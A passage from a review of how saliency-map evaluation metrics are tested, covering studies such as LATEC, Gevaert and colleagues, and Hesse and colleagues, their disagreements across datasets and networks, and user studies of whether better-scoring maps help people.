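For each saliency method, Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the scores from two metrics across the images. The single-pixel correlation metric was only weakly related to AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first, with coefficients from 0.00 for DeepSHAP to 0.34 for the gradient. Even when two metrics used the same order of removal and differed only in the replacement value, their correlation was between 0.57 and 0.77.

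AOPC scores under the two removal orders correlated at 0.11 to 0.77. These positive correlations don't show agreement, because a high AOPC is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first but bad when the least relevant are. DeepSHAP, at 0.77, tended to do well by one metric on the images where it did badly by the other, probably because some predictions collapse easily whichever pixels are overwritten.

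Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the metrics don't generally measure the same quantity. They also say that results from one model and one task can show only that such metrics can be unreliable and inconsistent, not that they always are. Gevaert and colleagues have compared metrics on more datasets and networks, as has a later benchmark called LATEC.

### Testing metrics with control methods

When two metrics disagree, one way to find out which is wrong is to test whether each ranks maps that ignore the model below real saliency maps. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) ran this test on 14 metrics in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, using nine saliency methods and three controls: random scores, an edge detector, and a blob that is always brightest in the middle of the picture. They used 2,000 ImageNet images with two convolutional networks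 and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with a third.

Six of the metrics were meant to measure faithfulness. Stassin and colleagues averaged each metric's scores over the images and compared the resulting rankings of the 12 methods. No two faithfulness metrics were significantly correlated in all three settings. But with only 12 methods to rank, a moderate correlation can easily miss statistical significance, so this result doesn't show that the metrics are unrelated.

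A more serious problem is that none of the six metrics consistently ranked all three controls poorly. Deletion, also called pixel flipping, ranked random scores well in tests with ResNet-50. A metric that checks whether the output rises steadily as the pixels appear ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on the other. The ranking of the real methods also changed with the replacement value, though it changed least for a version of deletion that removes whole patches.

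Whether a control should do badly depends on what the metric measures. The blob never changes, so a metric of robustness to small changes in the image should rank it first, and two of the three robustness metrics did. Random scores are different each time, so they do well on a test that rewards change after randomisation. The blob and the edge detector are imperfect controls even for faithfulness. Photographs often have the main object in the middle, and networks respond to edges, so both maps can be partly right by luck even though they ignore the model. Random scores avoid this problem because they don't follow the position of the object or the edges.

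Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, investigated why random scores can do so well. They overwrote pixels of ImageNet photographs and measured the output of VGG-16. The output fell faster when they overwrote pixels at random than when they overwrote them in the order Grad-CAM ranked them. Under the deletion test, random scores would therefore count as the better explanation.

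Deleting pixels in random order scatters isolated dots over the picture, while deleting them in Grad-CAM's order removes connected regions. To separate the effects of scatter and location, Wang and Wang overwrote a random selection of the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, out of about 50,000. The output fell faster than with either Grad-CAM's order or a fully random one. Grad-CAM had therefore found pixels that mattered, but scatter also improves the deletion score, even though it has nothing to do with whether a map is right.

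### Testing metrics by disturbing the image or the network

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, evaluate the metrics themselves, which they call meta-evaluation. Their method needs neither controls nor known answers. They add noise to the image or to the network's weights, compute new maps and see how the metric's scores change. The noise is minor if the predicted class stays the same and disruptive if it changes.

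A metric's overall score is the average of four checks, each scored from 0 to 1. After a minor disturbance, the scores it gives should have a similar distribution, and the saliency methods should keep their ranks. After a disruptive disturbance, the distribution should be different, and the scores should be worse.

They applied this to ten metrics on ImageNet, using three saliency methods. The highest and lowest overall scores both went to faithfulness metrics. Deletion scored 0.70, and Faithfulness Correlation, which overwrites groups of pixels and correlates the fall in output with the sum of their saliency scores, scored 0.48. After noise too weak to change the prediction, the methods kept their ranks in about 71% of cases under deletion but only about a third under Faithfulness Correlation, which is the rate that shuffling three ranks at random would give. Some of the instability under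 Faithfulness Correlation may be sampling error, since it uses randomly chosen groups of pixels.

Hedström and colleagues point out that no metric reached a perfect score, but their formula makes a perfect score nearly impossible. It averages four checks, one of which uses the p-value of a statistical test to measure whether two sets of scores are similar. If the sets differ only by chance, the p-value averages 0.5, and most of the metrics scored close to 0.5 on this check. A metric that was perfect on the other three would then average about 0.88.

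A more serious problem is the requirement that scores get worse after a disruptive disturbance. If noise has scrambled a network's weights, a map can still be faithful to the scrambled network, and a valid faithfulness metric should then score it well. Hedström and colleagues' check would count that good score against the metric.

### Testing metrics with faithful and unfaithful explanations

A more direct test uses pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful than the other. In 2022, Chan and colleagues proposed a measure called diagnosticity, which is the probability that a metric $F$ gives the more faithful explanation the higher score:

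$$D(F) = P\big(F(u) > F(v) \mid u \text{ is more faithful than } v\big).$$

The unfaithful explanations in this test were random scores. That makes the test easy, because a metric that can separate real maps from noise might still be unable to distinguish a good map from a mediocre one.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) made harder pairs for the explanations language models write about their own answers. They gave two copies of a model different false facts, for example that Rihanna is a researcher in the first and a lawyer in the second. Both copies should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

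One study tested seven metrics on four tasks, using two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. Only one metric had a diagnosticity above 0.5, the score expected by chance, in all eight combinations of task and model. That metric checks whether the model's answer stays the same when its written reasoning is reworded. Its scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.61 and differed from 0.5 by a statistically significant amount in only five of the eight combinations.

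One metric had a diagnosticity of exactly 0 throughout because it only labels explanations faithful or unfaithful, and the formula counts a pair as a failure when both explanations get the same label. The 0 therefore doesn't mean that the metric always rated the wrong explanation as more faithful. Another metric replaces the model's reasoning with dots. Its diagnosticity on the fact-checking task was 0.008 when it used these labels and 0.824 when it measured how much the prediction score changed. This makes 0.5 the wrong comparison for metrics that produce many ties.

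The test also fails if the model doesn't learn the false fact. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the edited model gave the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability than the other one. It almost always did in the fact-checking task but did so less than half the time in the analogy task, so some of the analogy pairs may be labelled the wrong way round.

These numbers do not cover metrics for saliency maps, but the same approach could work for them. Networks with hand-written weights already come with reference maps, and a researcher could pair each reference map with a plausible wrong one.

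Wang and Wang tested gradient times input on a linear classifier for MNIST digits, for which the method is exact. They scored its maps with the pointing game, using a box around the digit as the marked region, and the maps scored 100%. They then changed the weights of the top left pixel so that it added the same large amount to every class's score. The predictions stayed the same and the maps were still exact, but the pointing game score fell to 0%. One argument for the lower score is that the corner pixel never affects which class wins, so a map that explained the choice between classes would leave it out.

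### Known answers against removal scores

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, compared a removal metric directly with known answers. They made artificial time series of 150 steps, each with random noise and one pattern added at a random position. Each dataset used one type of pattern (a raised level, a pulse, a wave or a rising trend), which was either twice as strong or twice as long in one class as in the other. They trained two kinds of network on the eight resulting datasets and tested the gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion.

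The removal score is the average gap in class probability between removing the least relevant steps first and removing the most relevant first. The known-answer score measures how well the high values in a map pick out the steps that contain the pattern, scaled so that a random map gets about 0 and a perfect map gets 1. If removal scores are a good substitute for known answers, the two should rise and fall together, but their rank correlations for the different datasets and classes ranged only from −0.18 to 0.29.

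The two scores were also usually higher for opposite classes. The known-answer score was higher for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, while the removal score was higher for the other class in six. For example, with one network and a wave as the pattern, occlusion had a known-answer score of 0.31 for weak waves and 0.68 for strong ones. When the researchers replaced removed steps with zeros, occlusion's removal score was 0.56 for weak waves and 0.23 for strong ones. Averaging each score over both classes would hide this reversal.

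Part of the disagreement may arise because a two-class network has to put every series in one of the two classes, even a series whose pattern has been removed. If the network labels such a series "strong", removing the pattern from a strong series barely lowers the output, so even a perfect saliency map gets a low removal score.

Baer and colleagues conclude that removal metrics may not show whether a map has found the pattern that separates the classes. They also admit that their reference maps may be wrong, because the maps mark the whole pattern and a network might use only part of it, such as the step where a raised level begins. In that case a faithful map would have a low known-answer score, and its removal score could be more accurate. The two scores correlate only weakly, so they can't both be good measures of faithfulness on these data, but the correlations don't show which one measures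 it poorly.

### Reliability and validity

A reliability test can rule out a metric for a particular use. If negligible noise reorders a metric's ranking of the methods, as it did with Faithfulness Correlation, nobody can use a single run to choose a method, however they define faithfulness.

Passing the test is weak evidence of what a metric measures. Complexity, one of the ten metrics that Hedström and colleagues tested, measures how widely a map spreads its scores. The methods kept their ranks under it in every case, but it depends only on the map, so it would give the same result whichever network the map came from. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, both removal orders gave very stable average rankings, but one ranking was the reverse of the other. Deletion had the best overall score in Hedström and colleagues' ImageNet test, but it is also the metric by which random scores beat Grad-CAM.

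Agreement between metrics doesn't show that they are valid, because they can share a flaw. Two removal tests that reward scattered dots will both give a high score to a map full of them. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable metric need not be valid, and Tomsett and colleagues say that nobody can establish validity without ground truth. Diagnosticity comes closer to measuring validity because it uses pairs of explanations in which the researcher knows which one is more faithful, but it covers only the kinds of error in those pairs. A metric that always scores integrated gradients above random noise may still not help a researcher choose between integrated gradients and occlusion.

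## Do results carry over to other datasets and networks?

Most people who need a saliency map pick a method that did well in a published comparison rather than test many themselves. The comparison often used ImageNet photographs and a standard convolutional network, but they apply the method to their own network and pictures. Two large studies disagree about whether this is safe. Gevaert and colleagues found that results from one dataset may not hold on another, and they advise users to repeat the tests for each use. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) found that rankings of methods mostly carry over between datasets and networks, as long as the kind of data stays the same.

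### Eight datasets in three sizes

Gevaert and colleagues published a first version of their study in 2022 and a longer one in 2024. They give the number of saliency methods as 14 but list 17. They scored the methods with 14 metrics on 256 correctly classified images from each dataset.

| Image size | Datasets | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | small convolutional network |
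| 32 × 32, colour | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet-20 |
| 224 × 224, colour | ImageNet, Caltech-256 (objects), Places-365 (scenes) | ResNet-18 |

The study tested whether each method beat random scores by a statistically significant margin on each metric. On MNIST, most methods did so on nearly every metric. On Fashion-MNIST, Grad-CAM and its variants, guided backpropagation, deconvolution and SmoothGrad did significantly worse than the rest. The images in both datasets are the same size, and the networks had the same design, so the difference must come from the content of the images or from what the network learned from them.

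On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the three datasets of large images, the methods split into two groups. Grad-CAM, LIME and KernelSHAP produce coarse maps, while DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP score single pixels. Each group beat the other on some of the metrics. The three datasets of large images differed less from one another than the datasets of smaller images did.

The clearest reversal is between DeepLIFT and its much slower variant DeepSHAP. Their average scores were very similar, so Gevaert and colleagues counted how often DeepSHAP scored better on the same image. On ImageNet, it did so on 60% to 80% of the images for most metrics. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST DeepLIFT scored better on a majority of images for almost every metric. If the two methods were equally good, DeepSHAP's share of wins across 256 images would rarely fall outside 44% to 56%, so chance alone does not explain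 the ImageNet result.

But each of these three datasets had its own network. DeepSHAP may have done best on ImageNet because of the photographs, the larger images or the ResNet-18, and this comparison can't separate those causes. To separate them, one would have to train the same network design on all three datasets, or several designs on one.

Some metrics also change with the size of the image. IROF, the version of deletion that removes whole segments, cuts every image into about 100 of them, so a segment has about 8 pixels on MNIST and about 500 on ImageNet. As expected, removing segments and removing pixels gave more similar results on the small images. Sensitivity-n removes random groups of pixels and correlates the fall in output with the sum of their scores, but 100 random groups are a tiny sample of the possible groups in a large image. Gevaert and colleagues repeated the measurement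 100 times on each image and found that it was much less noisy on the datasets with large images if they removed random segments instead. A method can therefore rank differently on MNIST and ImageNet because the metric is coarser or noisier on larger images, even if the method's maps are equally faithful on both.

The randomisation test can also give different results on different datasets. Gevaert and colleagues left it out of the first version because it yields only a pass or a fail, but added it in 2024. They compared maps from the trained network with those from a fully random one, and counted a rank correlation above 0.2 in absolute value as a failure. Guided backpropagation failed on all eight datasets, while the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients had low correlations throughout. XRAI, a method that scores image segments, passed on MNIST and failed on other datasets.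 Its inventors had reported a pass after testing it only on MNIST.

### How LATEC ranks the methods

Klein and colleagues' benchmark, LATEC, covers three kinds of data: images, volumes (three-dimensional medical scans) and point clouds (objects stored as sets of points in space). For each kind, they used three datasets and three networks, two convolutional and one transformer. The image datasets are ImageNet, retinal scans and satellite photographs. They compared 17 saliency methods, three of which use attention weights and so apply only to the transformers. For point clouds, they also left out Grad-CAM and its variants. With 20 metrics, this makes 7,560 combinations, and they computed 50 scores for each.

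Eleven of the metrics are meant to measure faithfulness, six measure robustness to small changes in the input, and three measure complexity, or how widely a map spreads its scores. Klein and colleagues distrust the complexity metrics because these treat each pixel separately, so a compact Grad-CAM blob can count as more complex than a few scattered dots.

To rank the methods, they first normalise the scores. For each metric $m$, they take a method's median score over the 50 observations in each combination of dataset and network, then average the nine medians and rank the methods by the result:

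$$R_m(a) = \operatorname{rank}\Big(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{c=1}^{9}\operatorname{median}_{x}\, s_m(a,c,x)\Big).$$

Here $s_m(a,c,x)$ is the normalised score of method $a$ on observation $x$ in combination $c$. The attention methods have only three combinations, one for each dataset. A method's overall result for a criterion, such as faithfulness, is the average of $R_m(a)$ over that criterion's metrics, and the standard deviation shows how much those metrics disagree.

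Faithfulness metrics conflict a great deal. On images, occlusion has an average faithfulness rank of 9.3 out of 17, near the middle, but it comes 2nd or 3rd on three metrics and 15th and 16th on two others. One of the metrics that rank it high, region perturbation, covers square patches, much as occlusion does. The two that rank it low, deletion and pixel flipping, remove small sets of pixels, and occlusion can't rank pixels within a patch. Klein and colleagues found more generally that metrics with similar mechanisms tend to agree, and that a metric tends to give higher ranks to methods that work in a similar way. ROAD, which fills in removed pixels from their neighbours, even correlated negatively with deletion and pixel flipping.

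They also tested whether the metrics' ranks for each method varied significantly less than random ranks would. On images, the ranks did so in only about 27% of cases for gradient times input, DeepLIFT, occlusion and ScoreCAM (a variant of Grad-CAM that needs no gradients), but in a large majority of cases for DeepSHAP, KernelSHAP and Expected Gradients (which averages integrated gradients over a sample of reference images). Consistent ranks don't mean that a method is good, since most of the faithfulness metrics rank KernelSHAP near the bottom.

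The metrics disagreed about as much on one dataset or network as on another. On volumes, for example, the average standard deviation of a method's faithfulness ranks was between 3.1 and 3.6 for each of the three networks. Random ranks would give about 4.0 with 14 methods and 4.9 with 17. Switching to another dataset or network is therefore unlikely to make the metrics agree.

### How much the rankings changed

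Klein and colleagues describe the differences between datasets of the same kind as minor. They also describe the differences between convolutional networks and transformers as minor, except for LRP and for Grad-CAM and its variants. Their appendix lists overall faithfulness ranks for both types of network. In the table, the first number is the rank for convolutional networks and the second is for transformers. The lists for images and volumes have 14 methods for convolutional networks and 17 for transformers, and the lists for point clouds have 11 and 14.

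| Method | Images | Volumes | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 and 1 | 5.5 and 1 | 11 and 7 |
| DeepSHAP | 2 and 3 | 4 and 6.5 | 9 and 8.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 7 and 11.5 | 2.5 and 4 | 2.5 and 4.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 and 9.5 | 14 and 16.5 | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 4 and 14 | 13 and 16.5 | – |
| LRP | 11.5 and 16.5 | 12 and 13 | 5 and 13.5 |
| LIME | 14 and 16.5 | 9.5 and 15 | 2.5 and 2 |

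Some of these differences seem too large to call "minor". Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the gradients differently, is one of the best methods for convolutional networks on images but one of the worst for transformers. Klein and colleagues suggest that the last layers of different networks don't represent the same things, which would affect every method that computes its map from one late layer. LRP had to use a different rule on the transformers, so its two ranks are for different versions of the method.

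One can summarise the appendix by re-ranking the methods that two lists share and correlating the new rankings. The rank correlation between convolutional networks and transformers is 0.72 on images, 0.88 on volumes and 0.60 on point clouds. The next table gives the correlations between kinds of data.

| Lists compared | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Images and volumes | 0.16 | 0.66 |
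| Images and point clouds | −0.33 | 0.07 |
| Volumes and point clouds | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Each of these numbers is uncertain because it is based on only 11 or 14 methods. But on the whole they support Klein and colleagues, since a ranking carries over fairly well to another type of network and hardly at all from images to point clouds. The comparison between images and volumes is less clear, because the transformer rankings for the two are nearly as similar as the two image rankings are.

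The appendix results only partly support their recommendation of Expected Gradients, which they describe as consistently among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness. The recommendation holds for images and mostly for volumes, but for convolutional networks on point clouds, Expected Gradients ranked last of 11 methods on faithfulness and 10th on robustness.

Klein and colleagues advise against LIME and KernelSHAP for high-dimensional data, but the two methods' low ranks on images are mainly evidence against using them with so few altered copies of each image. They divided each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, or 196 squares for a 224-pixel image, but gave both methods only 10 copies to learn from, which is far too few to estimate 196 separate coefficients reliably. Undersampling can't explain why LIME did better on point clouds, though, because there it had 10 copies for about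 a thousand points.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies looked at different things, and their results conflict less than their conclusions do. Klein and colleagues average over datasets before they rank, which can hide changes in which method is better. Suppose method A has median scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 on three datasets, and method B has 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. A ranks first because its average is higher (0.60 to 0.57), although B is better on two datasets. When Klein and colleagues compare single datasets, they still average each method's rank over the metrics. If a method gains five places on one metric and loses five on another, its average rank stays the same. Gevaert and colleagues kept the metrics separate, so they would have reported both changes.

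The studies also differ in image size. Gevaert and colleagues used images ranging from 28 to 224 pixels, whereas LATEC's image datasets all use large images. When Gevaert and colleagues compared only datasets of large images, they also found fewer differences between datasets. Their strongest evidence that rankings depend on the dataset comes from comparisons with small images, which LATEC's image results don't cover.

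A small change can also reverse the order of two methods with nearly equal scores, though it won't move the best method to the bottom. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP were such a pair in Gevaert and colleagues' study. If two adjacent methods swap places, the correlation over 14 methods can stay high, but a user choosing between those two gets the opposite advice.

The two studies support each other on this pair. In LATEC's appendix, DeepSHAP ranks above DeepLIFT on images and below it on volumes and point clouds, for both convolutional networks and transformers. So DeepSHAP did better on large images in both studies, but not on MNIST or the three-dimensional data. In LATEC, the order on each kind of data was the same for both types of network, so the network alone is less likely to explain Gevaert and colleagues' reversal.

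### Comparing one network with another

Deletion scores are a poor guide to whether saliency maps are more faithful for some networks than for others, because the scores depend on how confident each network is. A network that gives every class a more moderate probability will have a different deletion score even if its maps are just as good.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, therefore designed the in-domain single-deletion score. They divide an image into 16 patches, blank out one at a time, and record how far the raw class score falls. They then add up the map's scores within each patch and compare the two orders:

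$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\big(a_n, \Delta_n\big),$$

where $a_n$ lists the map's total for each patch of image $n$, $\Delta_n$ lists the falls in output, and $r$ is the rank correlation. With four patches, suppose the output falls by 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the map's totals are 2, 4, 1 and 0. The map has swapped the two most important patches, so $r$ is 0.8. Doubling all the network's scores would change nothing, because only the order counts.

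An image with a blank patch would normally be out of distribution. To avoid this, Hesse and colleagues first fine-tune the network on training images, half of which have one random patch blanked out. Because the patch is random, its position can't reveal the class the way the shape of the erased area can in ROAR. They also need only one fine-tuned network for all the saliency methods.

The drawback of fine-tuning is that the tests no longer evaluate the original network. After fine-tuning, ResNet-50's probability for the correct class had changed by 0.049 on average. The original ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two quite different networks, differ by 0.133. Hesse and colleagues reasonably take the smaller number as a sign that the network still uses similar features, but a change more than a third as large as the difference between two architectures isn't negligible.

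They compared 23 methods, counting variants, on the ImageNet validation set. Among the methods that work with any network, integrated gradients with random reference images scored highest on ResNet-50, but it reached only 0.25. SmoothGrad lowered the scores of the methods they combined it with. The ranking barely changed when they used random or blurred patches instead of blank ones, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96. The score is therefore much less sensitive to the replacement value than deletion is, at least for these three values.

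They then changed the network. Scores were higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lower on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Scores fell as ResNets deepened from 18 to 152 layers, and for most methods they also fell when the network became wider. Removing batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers, raised the score of every method tested. Also removing the constant terms from the layers raised almost all the scores further. Computing the maps for class probabilities instead of raw class scores lowered the results of nearly all methods.

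The last result is probably due in part to the metric. The metric measures the fall in the raw class score, so a map that explains the raw score has an advantage over one that explains the probability.

Deep networks may also score lower because they use more redundant evidence, rather than because the maps describe them less well. The metric removes one patch at a time, so it undervalues such evidence, as the single-removal test did with the dog detector. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they don't test combinations of patches.

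The same property helps explain why a network called BagNet-33 has the highest score, 0.797. It classifies small windows of the image separately and averages the results, so a patch's contribution depends little on the rest of the image. Removing one patch at a time therefore measures that contribution accurately. BagNet-33 is easier to explain, but the metric also suits it unusually well.

More accurate networks tended to score lower, but how much accuracy was lost for a given gain in score varied widely. B-cos ResNet-50, a version with redesigned layers that produces its own maps, scored far above the ordinary ResNet-50 and was only about one percentage point less accurate (75.8% versus 76.9%). Someone still choosing a network may gain more from such a design than from comparing saliency methods on an ordinary network.

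The ranking of methods stayed fairly stable across VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the transformer, even though the scores changed a lot. Grad-CAM was again among the exceptions. It and a close relative tended to do best on networks with high scores, while integrated gradients with random references did best on networks with low scores. LATEC found a similar drop in Grad-CAM's rank on transformers, using different metrics.

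### When the method changes the ranking of the networks

A comparison of networks can depend on the saliency method, and vice versa. Elangovan and Ting (2026) show the first effect with chest X-rays in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. They trained three convolutional networks to distinguish healthy lungs from four conditions, training only the top layers in the first stage and deeper layers as well in the second. For each network, they compared the saliency maps from the two stages on 2,430 test images that all three networks had classified correctly in both stages. Their main measure was intersection over union, which here measures how much the areas highlighted by the two maps overlap.

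| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with LayerCAM, which weights each position in the feature maps by its own gradient. Switching to Grad-CAM++ makes DenseNet201 look the most stable and lowers InceptionV3's figure for COVID-19 images from 0.720 to 0.404. All three networks had nearly the same predictive performance, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed these differences.

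Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, but only the first two networks change places. ResNet50V2 has the lowest overlap under both methods, which they treat as a failure of that network. But they also report the correlation between the two maps, and by that measure ResNet50V2 is the most stable network under both methods, at 0.403 and 0.506. Under LayerCAM, InceptionV3 is first by overlap but last by correlation, at 0.220. The ranking therefore also depends on the similarity measure, as it did in the randomisation tests.

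They conclude that a claim about stability should name the saliency method or cover several. Their data support this, and it would make sense to name the similarity measure too. The results don't show which maps are faithful, because the networks kept learning between the two stages and a faithful map may have had to change.

### Which kinds of transfer have evidence

The strongest evidence concerns different versions of one network. Duan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, found that the ranking of eight methods was highly consistent across checkpoints (versions of a network saved during training). Hesse and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with different random seeds and got rank correlations of at least 0.996. A developer who updates a network slightly probably doesn't need to repeat the whole comparison. But Hesse and colleagues'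 runs started from the same pretrained weights, so they don't show what happens when a network is retrained from scratch.

The evidence is mixed for different networks on similar pictures. Hesse and colleagues and LATEC both found fairly stable rankings, except for the Grad-CAM family. Duan and colleagues tested six networks on four datasets, removing pixels in both orders, and found that rankings varied between networks and between datasets. Averaging may again explain the difference, because LATEC's overall ranks average over many metrics, while Duan and colleagues kept their cases separate. If so, a published average can help rule out methods that do badly almost everywhere, but it can't help choose between two good ones.

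Little evidence supports applying results from small images to large ones, or from photographs to point clouds. Whether results transfer between vision-language models is still largely unknown, and Gong and colleagues compared methods on only one such model. The results for attention methods in LATEC are also a reason for caution. The best of these methods weights a transformer's attention by relevance to the predicted class. On images, it ranked first on three faithfulness metrics and last on another.

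Gevaert and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing a saliency method. The user picks a control, such as random scores or an edge detector, and selects metrics that suit the task. The user then discards methods that fail the randomisation test on their own network or don't score better than the control, and compares the remaining methods image by image. If a method that needs more compute scores better on only 55% of the images, one that needs less may be good enough.

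## Do maps that score better help people?

When metrics rank saliency methods differently, a developer could choose between the metrics by testing which maps help people most. This works for faithfulness metrics only if people do better with more faithful maps. In that case, if users do better at some task with Grad-CAM than with integrated gradients, the result favours a metric that ranks Grad-CAM higher. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020), a position paper, recommends judging explanations by practical tasks such as finding flaws in a model.

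### Maps with a known amount of error

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, ran what they describe as the first test of this question with controlled levels of correctness. They generated random curves of 200 points and added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), 30 points long, at a random position in each. The curves already had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to spot without the heatmap that marked it. The researchers used no real network. They presented the class labels, which always matched the added peak or valley, as an AI's decisions.

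To make a map less correct, they slid the highlighted area sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it lay on the peak or valley. At 70%, 21 of its 30 points were still on the peak or valley. The colours and smoothness stayed the same.

Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps of only one level. They predicted the AI's label for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 without, always with the heatmap in view. Researchers call this task forward simulation. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The heatmap shows where to look but not which class the curve belongs to, so participants had to work out that peaks mean A and valleys mean B.

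| Overlap with the peak or valley | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and lower at 70% than at 85%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017. Between 70% and 55%, Baer and colleagues found no significant loss and could rule out a loss of 0.10, which would be two more errors in 20 curves.

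They take this as a sign of a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make no difference. But at 70% people were only 0.044 above chance, so a further loss of 0.10 would have put them below it, and it is unsurprising that the results rule out a loss that large. A steady decline that stops once people reach chance would produce much the same four averages.

The averages also obscure a split between participants who learned the task and those who didn't. With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 participants reached an accuracy of at least 0.8, while many of the others stayed near chance. When map correctness was 70% or 55%, nobody got above 0.75. Less correct maps therefore mainly reduced the number of people who learned the task at all.

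Baer and colleagues can't say why so many people failed with fully correct maps, but the participants' descriptions offer some clues. When asked what pattern the AI used, 31 of the 51 named something other than the actual pattern, such as the trend of the curve or the position of the highlight. Six described only the heatmap and no feature of the curve. A correct map shows users where to look, but they still have to work out that a peak means A, and many didn't. Even among the 23 who predicted well, only 12 could name the rule. The others may have learned to match shapes to labels without being able to explain how.

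Participants' opinions of the maps were a poor guide to their own accuracy. When the maps were 55% correct, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although only two of the 48 could name its rule. Ratings correlated with accuracy mainly when the maps were fully correct, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43. Researchers still use ratings as evidence, though they can't replace measuring what people can do with a map. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave enough information and inspired trust in the classification.

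The experiment shows that a large loss of correctness can matter to people. It doesn't show whether a typical difference between two published methods matters, because nobody knows what change in overlap corresponds to a gap of, say, 0.02 in deletion score. It also tested only one kind of error, in which the highlight is shifted sideways.

### Real saliency methods on photographs

Earlier studies used real networks and existing saliency methods, so their researchers didn't know how faithful each map was. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to accept or reject the labels a ResNet-34 had given to photographs. A third of the labels were right, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were mistakes the team had caused by slightly altering the photographs.

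All participants saw the label and the network's confidence in it. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small area that best preserves the class score. Others saw the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class. One group saw a control map from a program that highlights the main object in a picture without using the classifier.

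On ImageNet, average accuracy was 72.4% with the confidence score alone, 72.6% with Grad-CAM, 73.9% with extremal perturbation and 72.1% with the control map. Accuracy was highest with the similar pictures, at 76.1%. On photographs of 120 dog breeds, extremal perturbation lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 56.7%, and Grad-CAM made no significant difference.

Nguyen and colleagues also correlated people's accuracy on each image with three automatic scores of its map, including the pointing game and intersection over union. The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.22. This is limited evidence against automatic metrics in general, because all three scores use boxes that people had drawn around the object, and *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns against reading such scores as measures of faithfulness. The correlations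 therefore don't show whether deletion or insertion scores would predict people's accuracy. The numbers of participants and images also imply that only about two people judged each image with each kind of map. An average of two yes-or-no answers is very noisy, which would weaken any correlation.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested a faithfulness metric in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed about 240 for each of three tasks, with 30 in each condition. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions and, in most conditions, saliency maps. They then predicted the network's output for seven new images without maps. In the first task, the network used the background to tell huskies from wolves. The second task used two families of leaves that a layperson can't tell apart, and the third used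 two species of fox that the network often confused.

The table gives each method's usefulness score, combined over the three rounds. The score is participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who trained without maps, so a score above 1 means the maps helped. The control map highlights whatever stands out in a picture, without using the network.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
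|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM helped most with huskies and wolves, where accuracy in the last round was 84% with its maps and 63% without maps. The plain gradient gave no significant benefit there but was among the best methods for leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

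Deletion scores did not predict these results. On the two tasks where maps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores, and the overall relation between deletion score and usefulness was weak and possibly negative. Either people can't use the properties that give a map a good deletion score, or deletion measures faithfulness poorly, and the data don't show which. Six methods are also too few to rule out a modest positive relation.

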